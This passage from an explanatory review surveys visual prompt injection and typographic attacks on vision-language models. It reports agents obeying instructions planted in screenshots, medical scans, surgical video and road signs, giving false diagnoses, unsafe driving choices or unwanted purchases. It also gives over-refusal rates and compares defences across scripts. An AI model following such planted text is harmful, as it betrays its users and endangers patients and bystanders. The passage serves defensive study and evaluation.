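Only the computer-use results are good evidence about text in images, because Anthropic's computer-use agent works from screenshots. The browser agents could also find the planted text in the page's HTML. DeepSeek-V3, a language model that can't process images, attempted every malicious task on Amazon, Booking.com and the BBC, so an agent didn't need image input to follow the planted instructions.

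Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's built-in defences for the lower rates of its computer-use agent. But the two kinds of agent faced different test cases and received the text in different ways. Sonnet 3.7 also did worse on Messenger as a computer-use agent, attempting 59% of malicious tasks, compared with 23% as a browser agent. Messenger has only about 23 cases, so that result is uncertain, but the defences didn't help everywhere.

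Claude Sonnet 3.7 was usually easier to mislead than the older Sonnet 3.5. On Booking.com, Sonnet 3.5 recognised the attack in 64.4% of cases and Sonnet 3.7 in 16.7%, so the low rate at which Sonnet 3.5 was misled there was mostly not due to a failure to read the instructions. On email, both models recognised fewer than 16% of the attacks, perhaps because a request in an email looks more normal than one in a pop-up on a news site.

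An agent can also be too weak to carry out the attack. Cao and colleagues tested UI-TARS, a model trained to operate graphical interfaces, and found that it followed the planted instructions but couldn't complete the malicious tasks. That protection would disappear as the agent became more competent. Even an incomplete attack can do damage, for example if the agent leaks a private file by uploading it but fails to delete the original.

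### Medical images

A planted instruction can also change a diagnosis. Clusmann and colleagues took images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, including scans, endoscopy pictures, tissue slides and photographs of skin. They asked each model to describe the image and report any abnormality. To attack the model, they added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. They typed it into the prompt, wrote it on the image, or wrote it on another image shown just before.

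| Model | Cancers missed without attack | Cancers missed with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

These rates combine all three routes, so they don't isolate the effect of text in images. Typed instructions and instructions on the image itself did harm in most cases, while instructions on the preceding image did less harm. The models also missed many cancers without any attack, which alone would rule them out as diagnostic tools.

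Attackers would want the writing to escape a doctor's notice, so the researchers also tested faint and tiny text. GPT-4o and Reka Core missed about as many cancers with these as with large, clear letters. With faint text, Claude 3 Opus's miss rate fell from 69% to 14%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 58% to 33%. The Claude models may not have been able to read the faint letters. Asking them to transcribe the text would have shown whether they had read it and ignored it.

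A reminder to behave ethically lowered the attack's success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but it didn't protect the other three models. Most of these models followed the instruction to call a tumour healthy, even though a model that detects the tumour can recognise that instruction as harmful, unlike an instruction to buy socks.

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), including Clusmann, later tested four models on surgical video rather than still images. Their study, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, used 100 clips and eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding, polyps or a surgical sponge left in the body. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

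| Model | No attack | Typed attack | Text briefly on screen, early in clip | Text on screen throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 22% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 39% | 16% |

Text that stayed on screen throughout did about as much damage as a typed attack, and neither was consistently more effective. Text shown only briefly did less harm but still lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score by 31 points.

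For bleeding, Zhang and colleagues used on-screen text that stated a false finding instead of giving a command. On ten clips with visible bleeding, text stating that there was none lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77% and Qwen2.5-VL's from 100% to 42%. On ten clips without bleeding, the opposite claim lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3%. By the definitions used here, these are wrong-label attacks. They could still mislead a model that perfectly separated data from commands, because medical displays often carry text that a model should rely on.

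Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. The false text made these intermediate answers less accurate, and they conclude that it disrupts perception, not just the final decision. The models may instead have detected the blood but written intermediate answers to match the text.

### Robots and vehicles that read signs

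Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested signs that an attacker could place in front of a camera. Their three simulated tasks were landing a drone on a safe roof, tracking a particular car from the air, and choosing a driving action. The attacker can't see inside the model but knows its task and typed prompt, and can test signs on it beforehand. The researchers searched for signs that worked on one set of images, then tested them on new ones. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's chosen output on the new images.

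| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5-8B, no sign | InternVL2.5-8B, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Car tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

The columns without a sign show how often a model makes the attacker's preferred choice by mistake. InternVL did so in a third of the driving images, and the sign raised that rate by only about 18 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the sign accounts for nearly all such choices.

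Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability on new images to its better text recognition. That would fit the pattern in jailbreak tests, where models must read a request before they can comply with it. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the comparison doesn't include a separate reading test. *Reading Between the Pixels* provides more direct evidence that legibility matters. Heavily blurring its jailbreak images cut the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 18.0% to 0.7%.

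The researchers then printed signs for a small robotic car with another vehicle blocking its path, so the correct decision was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly chose to proceed in 4.3% of the camera images. With a sign on the vehicle ahead, it did so in 87.8%, and with a sign beside the route, in 92.5%. InternVL's error rate rose from 17.4% without a sign to 54.3% with one on the vehicle and 42.1% with one beside the route.

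In one of these cases, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned both the obstacle and the risk of a collision, then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. The model apparently detected the danger but gave the writing more weight, whereas Zhang and colleagues' surgical models described the scene itself less accurately.

Some of the signs made false claims instead of giving orders. In a flight simulator, the drone always chose a clear roof over a debris-covered one until a sign called the debris-covered roof safe, after which it went there in 92% of runs. In the tracking task, false police lettering led the system to mistake a civilian car for a patrol car. A drone that ignored every written command would still need to check such claims against what it sees.

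### What developers report about current models

Anthropic published more recent results in September 2026 in the system card, a developer's report on model testing, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. One test came from the security firm Gray Swan, which selected 1,804 attacks from public competitions because they worked against several models. The attacks cover 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use through a graphical interface.

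Single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. In the graphical interface, the setting most dependent on images, the 15-attempt rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for tool use. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, 9.2%, and most fell between 24% and 53%. The comparison isn't exact because the models ran with different safeguards.

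Anthropic also reports tests with attacks tailored to computer use and browsing. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against models with extended reasoning turned on. The first two columns of results are from tests without safeguards designed to detect injections.

| Model | Computer use | Browser use | Browser use with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2.64% | 0% |
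| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 2.09% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 0.28% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% | 6.04% | 0.09% |

The computer-use test has 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each, while the browser test has 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. The attacks also differ, so the columns don't show which setting is safer. Reasoning seems to help Opus 5 resist attacks during computer use, since the attack success rate rose from 0.18% to 3.57% without it.

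Some of Fable 5.1's results come from older Claude models, which answer when a cybersecurity or biology filter blocks a request. In the browser test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks occurred in sessions that had switched to an older model this way.

These rates are far below those in VPI-Bench, where Sonnet 3.7 completed between 17% and 46% of the malicious tasks as a computer-use agent. The tests are too different to measure the improvement precisely, but test design alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so these figures don't describe its newest model.

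The tests include attacks through images but don't measure them separately. In the browser test, attacks reach the model through screenshots or the page's text, and Anthropic reports one combined rate. A model could resist injections in text almost perfectly and those in images less well, and the combined rate would not show the difference.

OpenAI and Google published less detail about some of their earlier models. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 included injection benchmarks but no separate rates for different kinds of agent, and that Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements without giving absolute success rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when attacks arrived directly in the chat and higher rates when they arrived through tools and outside content. This comparison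 does not separate typed text from text in images.

A low success rate can still matter when an attack is easy to repeat. If one attempt in a thousand succeeded, an attacker who reached a million agents would mislead about a thousand of them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Product flaws and real attacks

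Researchers have found related weaknesses in products as well as in test versions of agents. In 2025, the browser maker Brave reported that text in screenshots could carry instructions to AI browsers. In July 2026, DeepKeep reported a similar risk from images in code repositories. DeepKeep sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in publicizing such risks.

A product disclosure shows that an attack is possible outside a benchmark, but not that criminals have used it. The experiments on computers, medical images and vehicles are also demonstrations, in which researchers planted the text themselves. Cao and colleagues used copies of websites and invented user data, and Clusmann and colleagues used anonymised images in a simulated setting. Their success rates estimate how often an attack works once an agent encounters it, but not how often agents encounter attacks.

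Attackers also have much easier access in some settings than in others. Anyone can send an email or hold up a sign. To alter a scan or a surgical video, an attacker would have to get into the hospital's systems, tamper with the connection to the model, or change the image before the hospital receives it.

### Planted instructions in other scripts

An attacker may do best to plant text in a language that the model reads but people nearby don't. Because English speakers could easily notice an English sign, Burbano and colleagues also tested the driving system with signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. In the example they give for each, the system chose to turn left as the sign instructed, even though pedestrians were crossing.

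The Chinese sign shows that visual prompt injection can work in a non-Latin script, but one success doesn't show how often. A short command in Chinese is also fairly easy to read. Chinese is among the scripts that VLMs read best, so we can infer little from this result about Bengali, Khmer or Amharic. The other experiments varied the timing, visibility or purpose of the planted text, but didn't compare scripts.

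Poor script coverage would probably protect an agent from some planted instructions, just as it protected PALO from harmful requests. But an agent that can't read a Bengali instruction can't reliably use a Bengali website either, and once it learns to read the website, it can also read the attacker's text.

A model that can read an instruction planted in an image also needs to recognise that the text doesn't come from the user, and training in English might not fully carry over to other languages. Derner and Batistič found that refusals weakened more in Czech and Slovenian than in English when requests moved into images. Ignoring a planted instruction is a different skill from refusing a request, so their results only suggest what might happen.

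Researchers could test whether an agent resists an instruction or just can't read it by planting the same harmless instruction in several scripts, such as Bengali, and measuring how often the agent follows it. They would also ask the agent to transcribe the text, and give it the same instruction as a typed user request. If the agent can transcribe the text and carries out the typed request but ignores the planted version, it is resisting the attack. If it can't transcribe the text, the attack's low success rate shows only that the attacker chose a script the agent can't read.

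## Defences and the scripts they cover

Developers can add defences at several points between the arrival of an image and the model's answer or action, rather than relying on the model to read text poorly. Each defence depends on a different component, so each covers its own set of scripts or languages.

| Defence | What determines its script coverage | Attack it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| OCR followed by text moderation | The scripts the OCR program reads and the languages the filter understands | Typographic jailbreak |
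| Encoder that responds less to words | The scripts that activate the parts the developer switches off | Wrong label |
| Safety training on images | The scripts and languages in the training examples, and how well refusal carries over to others | Typographic jailbreak |
| Defensive prompt | The scripts the model itself reads | Typographic jailbreak, sometimes visual prompt injection |
| Output filter | The language of the answer | Typographic jailbreak |
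| Confirmation before actions | Whether the user can understand the proposed action | Visual prompt injection |

### OCR followed by text moderation

A developer can run an OCR program on every image and send the transcript to the filter that checks typed prompts. Both steps have to work:

$$P(\text{caught}) = P(\text{transcribed}) \times P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{transcribed})$$

The OCR program may read fewer scripts than the model it protects. In tests by Kargaran and colleagues, the specialised program GLM-OCR and the general model Qwen3-VL-8B both transcribed 89.5% of Latin-script sentences near-perfectly. In nine mid-resource scripts, including Arabic and Devanagari, GLM-OCR transcribed 29.8% of sentences near-perfectly and Qwen3-VL-8B 67.1%. Their average character error rates in those scripts were 31% and 7%, respectively.

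A filter using GLM-OCR would therefore look like a good match for Qwen3-VL-8B in English but garble many requests in other scripts that Qwen3-VL-8B can read. This is an inference, because the researchers tested transcription, not moderation, and a filter might still recognise a harmful request with a third of its letters wrong.

Failed transcriptions can also be hard to detect. OCR models often turn an unfamiliar script into fluent-looking text in a familiar one, so the filter may receive harmless nonsense with no sign of the error. An OCR program that returns nothing is more useful, because the developer can then decide what to do with the unread text. Blocking it would also block harmless documents in Khmer or Amharic. Letting it through is dangerous only if the vision-language model reads the script better than the OCR program does.

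Another option is to have the protected model transcribe the image for the filter, which brings the filter's coverage closer to the model's. The match still isn't perfect, since LLaVA apparently picked up the gist of a harmful request that it couldn't transcribe.

Text moderation does little against the other two attacks, because neither the word "taxi" nor an instruction to put socks in a shopping basket is harmful. The filter can also block people with good reasons to show a model harmful text, such as someone who photographs a threatening letter and asks how to report it. To avoid this, the filter needs to check the typed question together with the transcript.

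A cruder approach is to remove the writing. As a comparison for its own method, *Dyslexify* used a text detector to find writing in photographs and blurred it. On photographs with wrong English labels drawn on them, five CLIP encoders identified on average 52.3% of the objects without a defence, 76.8% with blurring and 72.4% with the paper's own method. On ordinary photographs, blurring changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

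A detector only has to find writing, not read it, so it may work in scripts that OCR programs can't transcribe. The experiment used only Latin letters, so it didn't test this. Blurring could stop all three kinds of attack, but only in tasks where the model never needs the text.

### Encoders that respond less to words

Researchers have also tried to make the encoder itself less sensitive to writing. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes three earlier methods. One applies a learned transformation to CLIP's output. Another, PAINT, trains the model further on artificial attacks and averages the new parameters with the old ones. Defense-Prefix leaves the parameters unchanged and inserts a learned token before each candidate label.

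More recent methods look for the parts of the encoder that transmit words. Many CLIP encoders gather information from all the image patches into one extra vector, the class token, which then represents the whole image. Attention heads do the gathering. *Dyslexify* gives each head *h* a score for how much of its attention goes to writing:

$$T_h = \sum_x \frac{\text{attention from the class token to patches with text in image } x}{\text{attention from the class token to all patches in image } x}$$

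The method stops attention heads from contributing to the class token one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring head. It keeps a change only if accuracy under attack improves, and ends the search when accuracy on ordinary photographs would fall by a percentage point or more. It switched off between 8 and 29 heads per encoder, at most about a tenth of the total.

A head can attend to a word without passing on what it says. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, therefore also considered what each patch contributes to a head's output. For a feature the head might transmit, they calculated how much the feature would strengthen if the head paid more attention to patch *j*:

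$$\text{attribution}_j = A_j\,(V_j - F)$$

*A<sub>j</sub>* is the attention the patch receives, *V<sub>j</sub>* is the strength of the feature in that patch, and *F* is the average feature strength over the image, weighted by attention. Heads whose positive attributions fall mainly on writing are candidates for removal. The method needs 1,280 images and less than a minute of computation per encoder.

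The same team later identified these heads without adding text to images (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*). They looked at which pictures most strongly activated each head's features. Object features tended to be activated by similar pictures, such as several photographs of ducks, while the pictures that activated text features had little in common except writing. The table shows average accuracy across five CLIP encoders.

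| Defence | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100, a set of 1,000 attack images | Photographs with words added by an AI image editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 70.1% |
| *Dyslexify* | 81.3% | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| New method, always on | 80.5% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
| New method, on only when a head is unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 74.8% |

The largest gain was 46.9 points, for one encoder on a small set of sticky-note photographs. In the last row, the method changes a head only when that head's output is unusually strong, and most of the protection remains.

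The benefit mostly disappears in full VLMs. The team's earlier method raised accuracy on questions about pictures with misleading words by 1.0 to 1.6 points for Qwen3-VL models, 1.5 to 1.7 for Gemma 3 and at most 0.2 for InternVL3.5. These gains are tiny compared with those for CLIP, although the paper calls them substantial. In the later study, switching off randomly chosen heads helped about as much on the easy and medium questions, and the choice of heads mattered mainly on the hardest ones, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from suppressing words.

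One likely reason is that most VLMs pass the vectors for individual patches to the language model. Protecting the class token leaves the letters in those vectors. For VLMs, the researchers replaced the selected heads' entire output with zeros, but other heads may still carry enough information for the model to read the words. Replacing the whole encoder isn't a reliable fix either, since Westerhoff and colleagues found that a more robust encoder didn't make LLaVA more robust.

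Weakening the encoder's reading also makes a model worse at reading documents. *Dyslexify* measured this with a task in which encoders matched a picture of a word to the right entry in a list. With the shorter of two lists, the smallest encoder's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% and the largest one's from 74.8% to 54.5%. The encoder uses the same heads to read the total on an invoice and a false label on a clock. It usually processes the image without the user's question, so it can't pick out the words the user needs.

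Models made less able to read text in images are best suited to tasks that don't require reading. On one set of skin photographs, false labels lowered a medical CLIP model's accuracy at detecting melanoma from 84.1% to 62.1%. *Dyslexify* restored it to 81.4% without lowering accuracy on the unaltered photographs. A computer-use agent couldn't give up the ability to read, because it has to read menus and forms. An encoder that can't read would protect against typographic jailbreaks only because the model couldn't read the instructions, as already happens with scripts its encoder can't read.

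Another defence is to tell the encoder whether the text matters. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that represents either the object or the writing, depending on a typed prompt. Ordinary encoders' accuracy fell to 48.3% on ImageNet pictures with misleading words, and the new encoder did better when told to ignore the words. This would help a user who wants to identify a clock despite misleading text, but not an agent that needs most of the text on a web page and should ignore one planted sentence.

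It is unclear how these defences would work outside Latin script. In the November study, scrambled letter shapes gave almost the same ranking of heads as real words in a small encoder (correlation 0.98) and a similar ranking in a larger one (0.79). The heads seem to respond more to the look of writing than to words, so switching them off might also suppress Bengali or Arabic. Testing this would require false labels in those scripts and a measure of how much reading ability the model loses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure this loss even for the text they used.

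### Safety training on images

Developers can teach a model to refuse harmful requests in images without removing its ability to read, by training it on images of such requests paired with refusals. The training data must also include images of harmless text paired with useful answers, or the model may learn to refuse any image with writing in it.

This is a real risk, since Li and colleagues found that models already refuse some harmless questions when an unrelated harmful phrase appears in the image.

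Refusal training in one script may partly carry over to others. If a model represents a Hindi request in an image much like the same request typed in English, it can use what it learned from the typed version. But Derner and Batistič found weaker refusals for images containing Czech and Slovenian text, which shows that a familiar alphabet isn't enough. Training examples therefore need to cover languages as well as scripts.

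A model that refuses more harmful requests can also refuse more harmless ones. To measure this, Shi and colleagues translated harmless requests that resemble harmful ones into the ten languages of Lingua-SafetyBench and added matching images. The table compares how often models refused these requests with how often the same models gave unsafe answers on the benchmark.

| Model | Unsafe answers: English and Chinese | Unsafe answers: other eight | Harmless requests refused: English and Chinese | Harmless requests refused: other eight |
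|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 22.8% | 22.6% | 5.7% | 6.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 32.7% | 27.1% | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.1% | 32.8% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 53.7% | 56.7% | 1.0% | 1.1% |

In English and Chinese, Llama gave only slightly fewer unsafe answers than Qwen3-VL but refused four times as many harmless requests, so better safety doesn't always require that many mistaken refusals. Gemma gave fewer unsafe answers in the other eight languages but also refused more harmless requests, which suggests it was more cautious there in general. These results describe existing models, so they don't show what additional training on images would do. A test of that training would also need to put the harmless requests in images, since they were typed here.

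### Defensive prompts

Developers can add a typed instruction to each request without changing the model. A reminder to refuse harmful requests worked well on LLaVA in MM-SafetyBench, but later results are less encouraging.

Shi and colleagues tested a prompt that an earlier paper had recommended as a defence. It raised the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-VL by 73.5% in English and Chinese and by 52.4% in the other languages, compared with using no extra prompt. These increases would bring the Qwen3-VL rates in the table above to about 43% and 50%.

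The researchers suggest that asking for deeper reasoning made the model focus on following instructions. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asks for a thorough answer and doesn't mention safety. The result shows that a defensive prompt can backfire on a new model, but it provides little evidence about prompts that ask for refusal.

Another prompt lowered attack success slightly by telling the model to think in English before replying in the user's language, so that it could draw on its English safety training. This could help a model that reads Arabic but refuses harmful requests less reliably in it, though it can't help if the model misreads the request.

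A reminder may also make the model refuse harmless requests more often. Shi and colleagues measured false-refusal rates for models without these prompts, so their results don't show whether this happens. Clusmann and colleagues tried an ethical reminder against injections, but it protected only one of four models.

### Output filters

An output filter checks the model's answer and doesn't need to read the image, so its coverage depends on the language of the answer, not the script in the image. If a model reads a harmful request in Bengali and answers in English, the filter only has to recognise harm in English.

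A simple defence has the model check its own answer and replaces the answer with a refusal if the model judges it harmful. When Shi and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3, the attack success rate fell from 19.67% to 16.67% in English and Chinese, and from 25.33% to 19.71% in the other eight languages. About 85% of the successful attacks in English and Chinese still got through, as did 78% of those in the other languages. A model that has just given a harmful answer may not reliably recognise it as harmful.

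A separate filter could do better. The researchers used two language models, GPT-5 and Qwen-Guard, to score answers after the experiment. An output filter does essentially the same thing before the user sees an answer. People checked 3,840 of these verdicts, and the table shows how often they agreed with each model in five of the ten languages.

| Language of the answer | GPT-5 | Qwen-Guard |
|---|---|---|
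| English | 95.8% | 95.6% |
| Chinese | 95.1% | 94.0% |
| Arabic | 92.7% | 91.2% |
| Norwegian | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Finnish | 91.4% | 90.6% |

Agreement was lowest in Finnish, which uses Latin letters, though the difference from Arabic could be due to chance. All of these languages have a fair amount of training data, so the results may overstate agreement for Khmer or Amharic. The results also combine missed harm with false alarms, although a filter that wrongly blocks 5% of harmless answers causes different problems from one that misses 5% of harmful ones.

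Output filters are poorly suited to catching wrong labels and injections. A wrong label such as "This is a taxi" looks harmless, and so does an injected answer such as "I have added the socks". To detect either error, the filter would need to compare the answer with the image or with what the user asked for.

### Limits on what an agent may do

The last opportunity to stop an injection is just before the agent acts. The software that carries out the agent's commands can require the user's approval before making a payment, sending a message or deleting a file. It can also deny access that the task doesn't require, such as access to a folder of bank records when the agent is buying a desk lamp.

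These limits apply to the model's action, so they work the same way whether the planted instruction was in English, Bengali or a script that no OCR program can read. In the desk lamp example, the user would see socks in the order before paying.

Confirmation works less well when the harmful action looks like part of the job. Someone who has approved nine email replies may not check the recipient of the tenth. The approval screen should show the action itself, such as the recipient and the full message, rather than the model's description of it, which may be misleading if the model has adopted a planted instruction. Even then, users can't properly judge a message in a language they can't read.

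Asking users to confirm actions interrupts them but doesn't wrongly refuse their requests. Developers can reduce the interruptions by asking only about actions that are expensive or hard to undo, but a planted instruction may then succeed through actions that need no approval. Confirmation also can't correct a false diagnosis, and there may be no time for it when a drone is choosing where to land. Anthropic's low attack success rates with browser safeguards aren't evidence that confirmation works, because those safeguards detect injections instead.

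### When a model reads more scripts than its defences cover

Models are most exposed when they can read a script that their defences don't handle. Experiments have found this mismatch in safety training. Gemma 4, for example, usually refused typed Hindi requests but often complied with Makwana and colleagues' Hindi flowcharts. For separate filters, the mismatch is inferred from tests of OCR and judges, since those tests didn't include complete systems with filters.

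Upgrading a model can let it read scripts that its existing defences don't cover. A developer who switched to Qwen3-VL, which supports many more languages than its predecessor, but kept the old OCR filter might expose users to attacks written in many of the added languages. Tests of the older system wouldn't reveal the problem, because the filter would have looked effective when the older model simply couldn't read the text.

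Adding filters helps less if they are weak in the same languages. Suppose an input filter and an output filter each miss 10% of harmful requests in English. If their errors are independent, both miss 1%. If each misses 60% in another language, both miss 36%. The true figure would probably be higher, since both filters are likely to fail on the same requests.

Developers can look for scripts that the model reads better than its OCR filter by testing both on the same images in each script. Where the difference is large, they can use another OCR program, rely more on output checks, or restrict image input in that script until they have a better defence. Restricting input would also exclude harmless users, so developers should measure how many requests it blocks.

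### What an evaluation should report for each script

A safety test needs a harmless reading test alongside it. Researchers can ask the model to transcribe ordinary sentences drawn in the same font, size and layout as the harmful requests. In VISTA-Bench, Liu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helped InternVL3.5-8B on two of the benchmarks they used but made little difference to Qwen3-VL-8B, so both tests should use the same reasoning settings.

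Researchers should then report unsafe answers, refusals and off-topic answers separately. The invented results below show why.

| Text in the image | Harmless text transcribed | Unsafe answers | Refusals | Off-topic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Latin script | 97% | 3% | 90% | 2% |
| Hindi, Devanagari script | 90% | 22% | 60% | 8% |
| Khmer, Khmer script | 2% | 1% | 3% | 94% |

The remaining answers are safe and relevant, such as general advice to see a doctor. The model gives the fewest unsafe answers in Khmer, but only because it can't read the requests. It reads Hindi well and often complies, so better defences would help most in Hindi. The average unsafe rate across the three languages is below 9%, which hides both the model's inability to read Khmer and its frequent compliance in Hindi.

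The judge needs the original text from the image to tell whether an answer is relevant. Researchers should also test harmless requests similar to the harmful ones in each script, and run every test with each defence on and off. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a defence blocks harmful requests or everything written in that script.

Finally, speakers of each language need to check the judge. Overall agreement isn't enough, particularly when unsafe answers are rare. Let *p* be the true share of unsafe answers, *s* the share of them that the judge catches, and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly calls unsafe. The measured rate *m* is:

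$$m = ps + (1-p)f$$

If 2% of answers are unsafe and an automated judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, the measured rate is 6.7%. That is more than three times the true rate, even though the judge is right about 95% of the time. False positives like these may explain why the automated judge reported far more harmful answers than native speakers did for one set of Punjabi flowcharts.

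Speakers should therefore label a random sample of the answers that the judge called safe as well as those it called unsafe, without seeing its verdicts. Researchers can use these labels to estimate *s* and *f* for each language and correct the measured rate:

$$p = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

In the example, this gives (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 2%. The correction becomes unreliable when *s* and *f* are close, because the judge then barely distinguishes harmful answers from safe ones. If that happens for a language, its speakers would have to score the answers themselves.
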